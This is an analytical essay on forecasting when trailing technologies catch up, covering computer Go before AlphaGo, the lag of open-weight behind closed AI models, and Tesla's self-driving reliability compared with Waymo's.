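In 2006, Go programs began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many games from it, partly at random. They improved quickly. MoGo beat a professional in August 2008 with a head start of nine stones, and another in February 2009 with seven. Zen won with four in March 2012. Progress then seemed to stop, and Crazy Stone still had a four-stone head start when it beat professionals in 2013 and 2014.

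A line through the first three matches reaches zero stones in the first half of 2015, and a line through all five reaches it around the end of 2017. A line through only the last three is flat, so it gives no catch-up date. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, suggested "maybe ten years" to *Wired* in 2014, though he added that he disliked making predictions.

AlphaGo, from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. It combined tree search with neural networks that suggested moves and evaluated positions. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* that AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when it gave that program a four-stone handicap. AlphaGo was therefore more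 than four stones stronger than the older programs, a lead as large as the gap between programs and professionals two years before.

The line through all five matches was wrong by less than two years, which is much better than the expert's guess. Some of that accuracy was luck, because the programs and opponents changed from match to match and one stone more or less would move the projected date. The recent data were the most misleading, since a forecaster who looked only at 2012 to 2014 would have seen a plateau just before the largest jump in the game's history.

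Hardware explains some of AlphaGo's jump in strength. Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that AlphaGo looked less surprising given the computing power and research effort behind it. The version that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. But a version on a single machine was about as strong as Fan Hui, so the new method clearly mattered a great deal too.

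The Lee match also shows how little forecasters can learn from a few results after a trend breaks. Lee had seen AlphaGo's games from October and expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. That was reasonable against the October version, which had an Elo rating of about 3,140. Lee's was around 3,520, which gave him a 90% chance of winning each game. But AlphaGo gained roughly 600 points over the next five months, and nobody outside DeepMind had a second measurement of its strength from which to estimate how fast it was improving.

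### Whether anyone can forecast a break

Some forecasters see no need to predict individual breaks, because the slope of a trend that has been steady for many years already includes the average contribution of several past breaks. Computer chips, for example, improved at a fairly regular pace for decades while engineers replaced one manufacturing technique after another. On this view, adding an allowance for the next breakthrough to such a trend counts it twice. The long-run trend in the Go matches worked fairly well as a forecast even though it did not account for neural networks.

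Others, like Ge and colleagues, who use two sigmoids, judge each possible break separately, because past breakthroughs do not guarantee another. Progress in one field also gives little warning of progress in another. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that speech-recognition scores in 2013 might have helped to forecast speech recognition in 2015, but would not have revealed that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

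The size of the breaks determines how much the two views differ in practice. Suppose a system gains 12 points a year on average, entirely from breaks that arrive at random. If each break adds 1 point, there are about 12 a year, and a year's progress typically varies by 3.5 points around the average. If each adds 12 points, there is about one a year, the typical variation is 12 points, and more than a third of years bring no progress. A long trend is therefore a good guide when breaks are small, but a poor one over short periods when they are large.

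AI seems to lie somewhere in between. Ho and colleagues' September 2024 hindcast missed by only a small amount, which favours trusting the trend. But the effect of a change in rate grows every year, and by June 2026 the best model was more than a year of progress ahead of the non-reasoning trend, even measured at the new pace. Forecasts based on training compute would also have struggled. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that reasoning models had improved largely without bigger training runs, and took this as a sign that more such techniques remain to be discovered. That is plausible, though one success is weak evidence about when the next will come.

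The argument from long trends is stronger for the best system in the world than for any one follower, because many laboratories look for new methods and the best performance improves when any of them succeeds. A catch-up projection is usually about a particular company or programme, which may go years without a breakthrough of its own.

For a single follower, it makes more sense to state the chance of a break in the trend separately. In 2014, Monte Carlo tree search was the only advance of its scale in computer Go in about a decade. If such advances arrive at random once every ten years on average, the chance of another within two years was 18%, whereas extrapolating the recent plateau would have put it at roughly zero. The 18% is extremely uncertain because the rate is estimated from one event, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 67%.

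## Leaders that keep moving and followers that copy them

A follower can often use the leader's breakthroughs within months, even if it goes years without one of its own, but by then the leader has usually moved on. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* traces the early history with a composite of four benchmarks, on which Meta's open-weight Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. Open models didn't close that gap until July 2024, when Llama-3.1-405B scored 86, and by then GPT-4o was out. DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, three months after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models.

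### Why copying closes only part of a gap

The basic catch-up formula gives each system a fixed rate. If the follower copies the leader, its rate depends on how far behind it is, because a wide gap leaves a lot to copy and a narrow one leaves little. A simple model of this is

rate of change of the gap = r − a − kG

where G is the level gap, r is the leader's pace, a is the pace the follower would manage alone, and k is the strength of copying. A follower with a k of 2 gains an extra 2 points a year for every point it is behind. The gap stops changing when copying exactly offsets the leader's faster pace, at

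G = (r − a) / k

Suppose the leader gains 24 points a year, the follower would gain 8 alone, k is 2, and the gap starts at 24 points. At first the follower gains 8 points a year by itself and 48 by copying, so the gap closes at a rate of 32 points a year. Extending that rate in a straight line gives parity in nine months. But copying slows as the gap shrinks, and after nine months the follower is still 11.6 points behind. The gap settles at 8 points, which is a lag of four months at the leader's pace.

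The table shows what a forecaster would conclude by redrawing the line from the starting gap to the latest gap as new data come in. The first row uses the initial rate.

| Months since the start | Gap (points) | Projected further wait (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 17.7 | 8.4 |
| 6 | 13.9 | 8.2 |
| 12 | 10.2 | 8.8 |
| 24 | 8.3 | 12.7 |

Throughout the first year, parity appears to be eight or nine months away. Each new projection looks reasonable because the gap has shrunk, but the projected date keeps getting later.

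These numbers are illustrative, not fitted to data. The leader's pace, for example, is well above the 14 ECI points a year that Epoch AI has measured. Fitting the model would also be difficult, because different mixes of copying and independent progress can produce the same steady gap. With the same leader, a follower that makes no progress alone but copies with a k of 3 would also settle 8 points behind, as would a follower that gains 16 points a year alone and copies with a k of 1. If copying became impossible, the first would stop improving and the second would continue at two thirds of its previous pace.

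### The projection of 3 December 2026

In mid-2026 a chart circulated on Twitter that showed open-weight models closing in on closed ones. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, half-jokingly extended it in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026). He measured open models' lag on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, where it had been shrinking since about summer 2024. A line of best fit reached zero around 3 December 2026, about six months after he wrote.

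He then repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks. The average lag barely changed over the period, staying at just under five months. On the coding index, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, while on most of the other benchmarks their lag had grown moderately. The same method gave parity by Christmas or no catch-up, depending on the benchmark.

On 3 December, open models were about three months behind proprietary ones. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) reports figures from a tracker run by the engineer Sebastian Raschka. The best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

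Unlike Dborin, Raschka uses the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which keeps a fixed scale so that models from different years are comparable. The Intelligence Index shows no parity either. In late October its new version put Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 points behind the leader, according to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026).

A forecast of no change would have done better than the trend line. In June, yaroslavvb calculated from the Intelligence Index that GLM-5.2, the newest leading open model, was 3.4 months behind. That is within two weeks of Raschka's figure for December, though the agreement is partly luck because the two used different indices.

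The falling line also depended a lot on where it started. In yaroslavvb's data, the lag was widest in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind, and narrowest in April 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind. A line through those two points reaches zero in September 2026. If the line ends at GLM-5.2 instead, it reaches zero around the end of March 2027, so moving the endpoint to a release two months later delays projected parity by more than six months.

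Others made the same projection without joking. In July, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* quoted a technology executive who said the gap was "collapsing exponentially" from ten months to four and would soon disappear. But a gap that shrank exponentially from ten months to four would next fall to 1.6 months and then to about 0.6, without ever reaching zero.

### How large the gaps have been

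Epoch AI has measured the lag several times with the ECI, using different methods. In October 2025 it plotted the best open and best closed scores over time as two lines and averaged the horizontal distance between them. It counted an open model as level with a closed one if the difference in their scores was not statistically significant. For example, it counted DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, as having caught up with GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months. Since January 2023, the lag had averaged 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) and the score gap had averaged 7 points (interval 0 to 14).

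Epoch AI arrived at its four-month figure of May 2026 by comparing the best open model with past leaders on each day from 1 January to 28 May. The researchers resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated every model's ECI each time. They counted the open model as level with a past leader if it had the higher ECI in at least 5% of the samples. The gap was 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. Four months is slightly more than the 2025 estimate but well inside that estimate's interval, so the two results don't show that the lag grew.

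The seven-month Chinese lag comes from a third rule. Epoch AI compared the best Chinese and best American models each day and treated scores within one ECI point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Every model that led the index in those years was American, and no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

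China was seven months behind, while open models were three and a half months behind over almost the same years, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. The stricter rule for counting models as equal probably explains some of the difference. The open group also included American models such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which was level with the best closed model for a time in 2024.

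Epoch AI found the longer lag in cyber capabilities, six to seven months, for GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cyber index in October 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, released in June. On narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but on longer simulated attacks it performed only as well as Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

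Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, used METR's time horizons to put open models 4.4 months behind in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026). Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but the estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

| Source | Comparison | Period or model | Lag in months |
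|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 |
| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | Open and closed, time horizon | To September 2026 | 4.4 |
| AISI | Open and closed, cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed, cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 |
| Epoch AI | China and US, ECI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 (range 4–14) |

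### When the lag shrinks and the gap grows

When the leader changes speed, the gap in points and the lag in months can move in opposite directions. Suppose the leader in the copying model doubles its pace from 24 points a year to 48, about the change METR estimated at Anthropic. Three months later, the gap has grown from 8 points to 12.7, but the lag has fallen from four months to 3.4. Eventually the gap will grow to 20 points and the lag to five months.

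The lag falls at first because the follower is still passing scores that the leader reached before it sped up. The wider gap also gives the follower more to copy, so it gets through those scores faster than the leader did. If the leader halves its pace instead, the lag rises at first. After three months it has grown to 4.3 months, even though the gap has shrunk to 5.6 points.

Something similar may have happened in cyber capabilities. AISI's estimate of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open models, so the lag was shrinking. But in April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI had seen. A jump like that widens the level gap immediately, but it doesn't immediately change the lag, because the leader still passed the follower's current score on the same date as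 before. The lag grows later if followers take a long time to match the jump. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model in cyber at its release and still well below the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's longer estimate in October is consistent with a growing lag, although it used different tests.

A short lag can therefore go with a large gap in scores. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the shortest lag in yaroslavvb's data, at 2.2 months, but it scored 52 when the leader scored 60, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026).

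The better measure depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two models today needs the level gap and the prices. Safety planners need the lag, as do users who need only a fixed level of performance. The research firm RedMonk took the closed models of November 2025 as one possible standard for "good enough", and judged that open models had reached that level by April 2026, or July at the latest, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026). For users with that standard, open models have caught up, even if the leaders keep improving.

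### What distorts the measurements

Epoch AI warns that its estimates may understate the open-closed gap, because open models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are private. It thinks this is probably because developers of open models tune more aggressively to public tests. A revision of the Intelligence Index suggests the effect could be large. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released a new version that based 60% of the score on private questions or hidden answers, and the gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12.

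Secrecy doesn't explain all of that increase, because the revision also gave more weight to agentic tasks and the new tests may separate strong models more sharply. Results varied widely from test to test. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on a hard academic exam on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%, but it led every other model on a test of command-line work.

The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert assumes that Chinese laboratories focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones because they want to appear close behind. But he calls it naive to attribute their position to overfitting alone. Lambert (2026) describes the open models as strong, though less robust in long sessions, in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*. He notes that they trail far behind on a few unusual tests and do unexpectedly well on many others.

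Closed laboratories don't always release their best models, which also makes the measured gap too small. If a laboratory uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a follower that matches it four months after release is seven months behind. But followers have release delays too. According to @IT, developers are taking longer to publish a model's weights after announcing it, increasingly for commercial reasons rather than safety reviews. Meta published Llama 2's weights on the day it announced the model but took 96 days with Llama 3.1.

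Such a delay can more than double the apparent gap. When the new Intelligence Index came out, Moonshot had announced Kimi K3.1 Pro but had not yet published its weights. The best downloadable models scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader. The gap was 12 points if Kimi K3.1 Pro was counted. The weights were due a week later, and their release would have narrowed the gap without any change in what either side could do.

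The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights. By 3 December, 29 days later, it was 93 days behind because no better open model had come out. The lag grows by one day every day until the next such release, then drops. Raschka's figures for individual models, such as 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, are lags at release, when the lag is lowest. If open developers published a new model every 90 days and each was 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be 109 days. Epoch AI's day-by-day method includes the waiting time, so its averages should be higher than lags measured at release.

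Missing results can instead make the gap look too large. In October 2025, Epoch AI thought the latest gap was overstated because some new open models had too few benchmark scores to receive an ECI.

The gap is also wider for anyone who wants to run the model on their own hardware. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for it uses at least 64 accelerator chips. On the index in Mozilla's report, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below it.

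### How followers copy

The most open channel is publication. CzechCrunch's *Závod o AI nabírá nečekaný směr* describes a chain of borrowing among Chinese companies. DeepSeek released a model with 671 billion parameters and a report on how it had trained the model for $5.5 million. Moonshot used the method to build a model with a trillion parameters and published its solutions to the technical problems that came up. A few months later Zhipu, the maker of the GLM models, added a training system of its own. Because these companies were copying each other and not the American leaders, such exchange can continue even when the gap to the leader is small. In the model, it raises a rather than k.

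In distillation, the follower sends the leader's model large numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. This fits the catch-up model's assumption about copying fairly well, because the follower has little left to learn once the leader's model is hardly better than its own. The follower also has to wait for the leader to release each model, so distillation alone would always leave some lag.

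Followers can also buy training material. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning in simulated work environments, where a program checks whether the model has completed a task. According to Lambert, a few leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new environments, and trailing companies buy the same material later at a steep discount. Followers may also learn by hiring people from other laboratories, who bring knowledge that their former employers never published. Epoch AI lists talent beside distillation as a way for Chinese and open-model companies to compete, but knowledge gained through hiring is harder to observe than published methods or purchased data.

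Finally, reproducing the leader's old results takes less computing power over time. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 was released less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two ECI points of it. The Hindustan Times article *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* attributes some of this efficiency to American limits on chip sales, which gave Chinese laboratories a reason to design models that need less computing power.

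Falling costs can produce a steady lag without any copying, so a steady lag does not prove that a follower is imitating anyone. If the cost of reaching a given level falls by two-thirds each year, a developer with a third of the leader's budget will reach every level one year later.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation's role in followers' progress became a political question in July 2026. Less than a week after Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies were improperly distilling American models, and suggested that it might impose sanctions or ban American companies from using Chinese models. @IT reports that the American developers complain of breaches of their terms of service rather than of copyright, because the legal status of model weights is unsettled.

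Lambert thinks people who focus on distillation overlook how constantly followers change their methods for keeping up and how much reinforcement learning environments now matter. He expects Chinese laboratories to keep up on any benchmark for which someone can build a similar environment. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, described Kimi as a genuinely capable model, according to NDTV.

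Neither side has published an estimate of how much slower a follower would be without distillation, and the slowdown can't be inferred from the gap alone. But the copying model gives a rough idea of the effect. If distillation accounts for half of all copying, ending it would cut k from 2 to 1, and the gap would grow from 8 points to 16, or from four months to eight. If it accounts for a quarter, the gap would grow to 10.7 points, or a little over five months. In both cases the follower would fall further behind at first, then keep pace with the leader again. With a k of 1, the gap would take about eight months to move halfway to its new level, so a ban could look ineffective for some time even if it worked.

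This assumes that followers would not find substitutes, which seems unlikely if Lambert is right that they change methods often. It also assumes that the model's value for the follower's own pace includes no gains from distillation.

### What overtaking would take

The strongest evidence that open models will overtake closed ones comes from Mozilla's analysis of METR's time horizons. By its calculation, the task length that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling at the closed models' pace, and the faster growth of open models shrinks that gap by about 0.075 of a doubling a month. At that rate, open models would catch up in just under 11 months, around July 2027, and then pull ahead.

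The calculation is sound only if open models keep their faster pace when there is little left to copy. In the model, a follower can't overtake by copying, however large k is, because the extra speed disappears as the gap closes. It has to improve at least as fast as the leader on its own. A growth rate measured while the follower is behind includes both its own progress and what it copies, so the 3.9-month figure doesn't separate the two. Better evidence would be a follower that kept improving faster than the leader for a year or so while only a few points behind.

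Open models have caught up with closed models before, then fallen behind again. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* gives Mozilla's estimates of the gap on leading benchmarks. The gap fell from 8.04 percentage points in January 2024 to 0.5 in August and close to zero in February 2025, after DeepSeek-R1, then widened to 3.3 points as closed reasoning models improved. In Epoch AI's index, open models also drew level in 2024, when Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but fell behind again when OpenAI released o1-mini.

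A follower can also lead on one measure while trailing on others. Kimi K3 took first place on the Arena coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July 2026, the first Chinese model to do so. But it ranked third on one well-known programming benchmark and tenth on the Vals Index, which tests more practical agentic work.

Followers could reach the required pace if they share enough with each other, or if the leaders slow down. Lambert argues that if coding agents stopped improving, the leaders' advantage in their most profitable market would erode. They therefore have a strong reason to move into new areas such as law, accounting and healthcare, where training data are more private and he expects open models to struggle. If they do, open models may catch up on today's tasks while a new gap opens on others, a result he calls "perpetual catch-up".

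Between companies with similar resources, the lead can change hands. Haselhorst uses the ECI to plot how many months ahead of or behind Anthropic each of OpenAI's leading models was. An open-weight developer that took the lead would be in a weaker position than either company, because it would be giving its rivals the model itself. The former leader could then copy the open-weight developer more easily than that developer had been able to copy the former leader.

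The developer could avoid this by keeping its best model closed. OpenAI published GPT-2 but not GPT-3, and Meta moved from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark. Moonshot tightened its licence terms between Kimi K2 and K3. For open models to stay ahead, a company would have to keep giving away the world's best model when selling access to it would be most profitable. A Chinese company might well overtake the American leaders while keeping its best model closed. The gap between China and the United States would then close, but the gap between open and closed models would remain.

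## Rare failures and self-driving cars: Tesla against Waymo

Language models make enough mistakes on a hard test that a few hundred questions can show which model is better. Good drivers, human or artificial, can cover hundreds of thousands of miles between crashes, so a forecaster who compares self-driving systems has few failures to count.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project in 2009, carries paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. The software steers, brakes and changes lanes, but the owner must watch the road and remains responsible. Tesla also runs robotaxis on a version of this software.

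Tesla owners notice FSD improving from one update to the next, which raises the question of when it will match Waymo. In spring 2024, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI tried both in San Francisco. FSD needed two corrections in 45 minutes, while Waymo made no noticeable mistake in more than two hours. This is good evidence that FSD was behind, but hardly any evidence of how good Waymo was, because even a car that crashed once every thousand miles would usually get through two hours of city traffic without trouble.

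### What the two companies count

A disengagement happens when the driver takes over from the software or the software hands back control. It is critical if the driver had to prevent a serious incident, which is a matter of judgment. Tesla owners report both critical and other disengagements to a volunteer website, the FSD Community Tracker. A crash rate is the number of crashes over a given distance, usually a million miles.

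Tesla's crash rate for FSD describes the software and an attentive driver together. *Article 39*, a Tesla safety submission to European regulators, treats the driver's ability to take over as part of the system's safety. It reports 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile with FSD than when owners drive manually with active safety features on. But owners choose when to switch FSD on, and Tesla acknowledges that it cannot adjust the comparison for traffic, weather or time of day.

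Waymo's crash rate is for cars without a driver, although both companies have remote staff. Waymo's staff give advice that the car can reject, while Tesla's staff sometimes take control of the car. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* describes five collisions that happened after staff took control.

The two systems also drive on different roads. FSD works on highways and in towns across whole countries, while Waymo's published comparison with human drivers covers city streets in five areas. A change in the mix of roads can be mistaken for a change in the software. City driving rose from 36% to 42% of Tesla's FSD miles in about a year, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). If a system averages 40 miles per critical disengagement in the city and 724 on highways, that shift alone cuts its overall average from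 101 miles to 88.

Reporting rules differ too. Operators of driverless cars must tell the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about any contact that causes damage or injury. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) counts 797 such Waymo crashes in six months. Waymo cites estimates that human drivers fail to report about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police. In California, where Tesla's service still has human drivers, Tesla does not have to file the detailed trip data that Waymo must.

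### Eight versions away, or 2,370

Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving is stagnating after Elon said it is going exponential* reported the tracker's figures in early 2025. Owners averaged about 200 miles per critical disengagement with version 12.5 and 495 with version 13, which they had driven for about 33,000 miles. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads FSD at Tesla, had said unsupervised driving would need 700,000 miles per critical disengagement, because that is how far people drive between collisions.

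Version 13 multiplied the distance by 2.475. If every version does the same, the number of versions needed is

ln(700,000 / 495) / ln(495 / 200) ≈ 8

If every version instead adds the same 295 miles, the number is

(700,000 − 495) / 295 ≈ 2,370

Both calculations use the same two averages, so nearly all the difference between their answers comes from the choice of scale. Neither answer deserves much trust, because two points cannot show whether growth is linear or exponential. The exponential calculation also extrapolates a further 1,400-fold improvement from a single 2.5-fold improvement.

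Even the starting point is uncertain. An average of 495 miles between critical disengagements over 33,000 miles implies about 67 disengagements. Chance alone gives that average a 95% interval of roughly 390 to 640 miles. The projection therefore ranges from 6 to 11 versions, even if the figure of 200 miles for version 12.5 is exact.

The target is also a collision rate, while the trend is in critical disengagements, many of which would not have ended in a collision because the other car might have braked or the software might have recovered. If one in ten would have ended in a collision, then one collision per 700,000 miles corresponds to one critical disengagement per 70,000 miles, which is only five or six versions away. Nobody outside Tesla knows the true proportion. To turn versions into a date, a forecaster would also have to guess how often Tesla will release them.

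### Musk's claim of exponential improvement

In January 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, shared a chart of the tracker's highway data and called it exponential improvement. The distance per critical intervention had risen from 85 miles with version 12.5 to 724 miles with version 13.2. Hetzner (2025) raised several objections in *Elon Musk praises the ‘exponential improvement’ he’s seeing in Tesla’s full self-driving*.

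At the end of September 2024, Tesla replaced the hand-written rules in its highway software with an end-to-end neural network, which turns camera images directly into driving commands. The comparison spanned this change, because the average for version 12.5 included builds from before the switch. Progress looked much more linear among the builds released after it.

City driving, which had received its neural network earlier, improved only from 21 miles to 40. Reaching 700,000 miles would take a little over three more versions at the highway rate of improvement and about fifteen at the city rate. The city rate was more relevant because a robotaxi spends most of its time in the city.

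These numbers also conflict with Electrek's. An overall average cannot be 200 miles if the highway average is 85 and the city average is 21, so the two reports must have used different builds or definitions. Electrek found that version 13 had stopped improving in the three months after its release, and that its gain over version 12.5 was much smaller than the five- or sixfold increase Musk had promised.

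### An apparent collapse in version 14

The tracker later seemed to show a much larger jump and then a sharp drop. Version 14.1 reached 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, about 20 times the previous level on the tracker's main measure. The figure fell most of the way back with version 14.2. The blogger Roth used the tracker's underlying data to test three explanations.

One possible explanation was that Tesla had offered version 14.2 to its whole North American fleet with recent hardware, which brought in inexperienced drivers, who take over more often. But excluding testers with fewer than 50 miles changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point. Another explanation was that the software had got worse, but among the 17 testers with usable data for both versions 13 and 14, that share rose by 1.6 points on average. Build 14.3.2 did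 bring more disengagements of other kinds, which began to fall with the next build.

Roth concluded that the peak came from sparse data. Only a few early testers had version 14.1, and when critical disengagements are this rare, a single one can halve the average. As more people drove it, the average settled at about 1,500 to 2,000 miles on all roads, still several times better than version 13.

But chance alone is unlikely to explain the peak. The tracker's later city average for version 14 was 869 miles per critical disengagement, according to a comment on *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (DSHR's Blog, 2026). At that rate, we would expect about 11 critical disengagements in 9,300 miles, and the probability of at most one is about 1 in 4,000. The first testers probably also had easier drives, as Roth suggests.

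Version 14 tests the two projections made from version 13. The exponential projection was 1,225 miles (495 × 2.475), and the linear projection was 790 miles (495 + 295). Roth's figure is 1,051 miles for the version 14 build with the most data and 1,950 miles for all of version 14. The exponential projection was closer to both figures, but a roughly correct projection for one version is only weak evidence for a forecast that covers eight.

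Roth also projected when FSD would reach the reliability at which Waymo removed its safety drivers, estimated at 48,000 miles per critical disengagement on Tesla's mix of roads. FSD's figure doubles about every year on this fit, so it would reach 48,000 miles around 2031, with a stated range of 2030 to 2033. That range looks too narrow, because Roth's prediction interval for the mileage spans a factor of about 100 by 2032, or roughly three years of progress either way.

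Tesla began running cars without safety monitors before reaching that threshold, and by June 2026 it was doing so throughout the Austin area, according to Reuters' *Tesla rolls out unsupervised robotaxis in Austin* (2026). A company can remove the driver earlier if it restricts where and how fast the cars go, or accepts more risk, so a reliability trend measured on all roads is a poor guide to the launch date.

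### How many clean miles are enough

Suppose a car has driven N miles without a crash. If its true crash rate is p per mile, the probability of a clean record is e^(−pN). This probability falls to 5% when pN is about 3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. The 95% upper bound on the crash rate is therefore

p ≈ 3 / N

By the rule of three, a company needs 3 × 700,000 = 2.1 million miles without a crash to show that a car crashes less than once per 700,000 miles.

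A good car can easily fail this test. A car that crashes once per 1.4 million miles, half as often as the target, has only a 22% chance of completing 2.1 million miles without a crash. A company that has one crash can keep driving, but it needs about 3.3 million miles in total to reach the same conclusion. Strictly, the count should also restart with each major software version, because different software drove the earlier miles.

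The tracker's volunteers took about three months to log 33,000 miles with version 13. At that pace, 2.1 million miles would take them 16 years. Agent009's *Tesla Logs 10 Billion Miles Using Full Service Driving* reports that owners were driving about 29 million FSD miles a day by late April 2026, so Tesla's whole fleet can cover 2.1 million miles in under two hours. But those miles had a human behind the wheel, who may have prevented the crashes that the test is meant to count.

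Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. The company reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October 2026, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.96 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo estimates a rate of 3.25 per million miles for human drivers on the Austin streets it serves, so Tesla's cars appear safer than those drivers, at least on the slow routes they mostly use.

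The same record does not show that Tesla has matched Waymo, whose rate is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Cars as safe as Waymo's would average about two injury crashes in 3.11 million miles, with a one in eight chance of having none. Tesla would need about 4.5 million miles without an injury crash to show that its rate was lower. Even then, its cars might be safer only because they drive more slowly.

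Waymo's rate of severe crashes is also uncertain, because it has had so few. In 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, it had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and it estimates that human drivers would have had 58. That difference is far too large to be chance. But the 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from one such crash per 31 million miles to one per 440 million, so the rate a rival would have to match is uncertain by a factor of 14.

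The data for single cities are even thinner. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. In Los Angeles, it had no such crashes in 67 million miles, which puts its rate well below the human one. In Atlanta, it had driven only 8.6 million miles. Average human drivers would have had about two serious-injury crashes over that distance, and roughly a 15% chance of having none.

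### The long tail of rare situations

Most driving is repetitive, but the rest is made up of a very large number of rare situations, known as the long tail. Understanding AI lists wet cement, a tree on the back of a truck, and a woman in a wheelchair chasing a duck as examples. A safety driver may record several mistakes a day in a car that makes one every 50 miles, but may drive for weeks to find one in a car that makes one every 5,000 miles.

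Each tenfold gain in reliability may be harder to achieve than the last, depending on how rare the situations that still cause failures are. Suppose a company permanently fixes every kind of failure after encountering it once.

If there are 1,000 kinds of rare failure and each arises once per million miles, the car fails every 1,000 miles at first. After 2.3 million miles, the company has met and fixed nine tenths of them, and the car fails every 10,000 miles. Each further tenfold gain takes another 2.3 million miles.

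Now suppose one kind of failure arises every 1,000 miles, another every 10,000, another every 100,000 and so on. Each tenfold gain then takes about ten times as many miles as the one before. If the rarer kinds are also more numerous, the number of miles needed grows faster. With one kind that arises every 1,000 miles, ten that each arise every 100,000 and a hundred that each arise every 10 million, each tenfold gain takes about a hundred times as many miles as the one before.

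Progress does not necessarily slow when each improvement takes more driving than the last. A company whose mileage grows tenfold every two years can still improve exponentially if the driving required also grows tenfold every two years. Simulation also helps because engineers can produce rare events on demand, though only events that they think of or their software generates. A better general understanding of traffic may also fix many kinds of failure at once, including some the company has never encountered.

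Tesla's experience suggests that collecting miles is not enough. Musk had said that safe unsupervised driving would need 10 billion miles of FSD data. The fleet passed that mark by May 2026, but owners still have to watch the road. Understanding AI points out that Waymo's safety drivers documented each mistake, while Tesla's customers mostly don't, so Tesla has far more data but less information about what went wrong.

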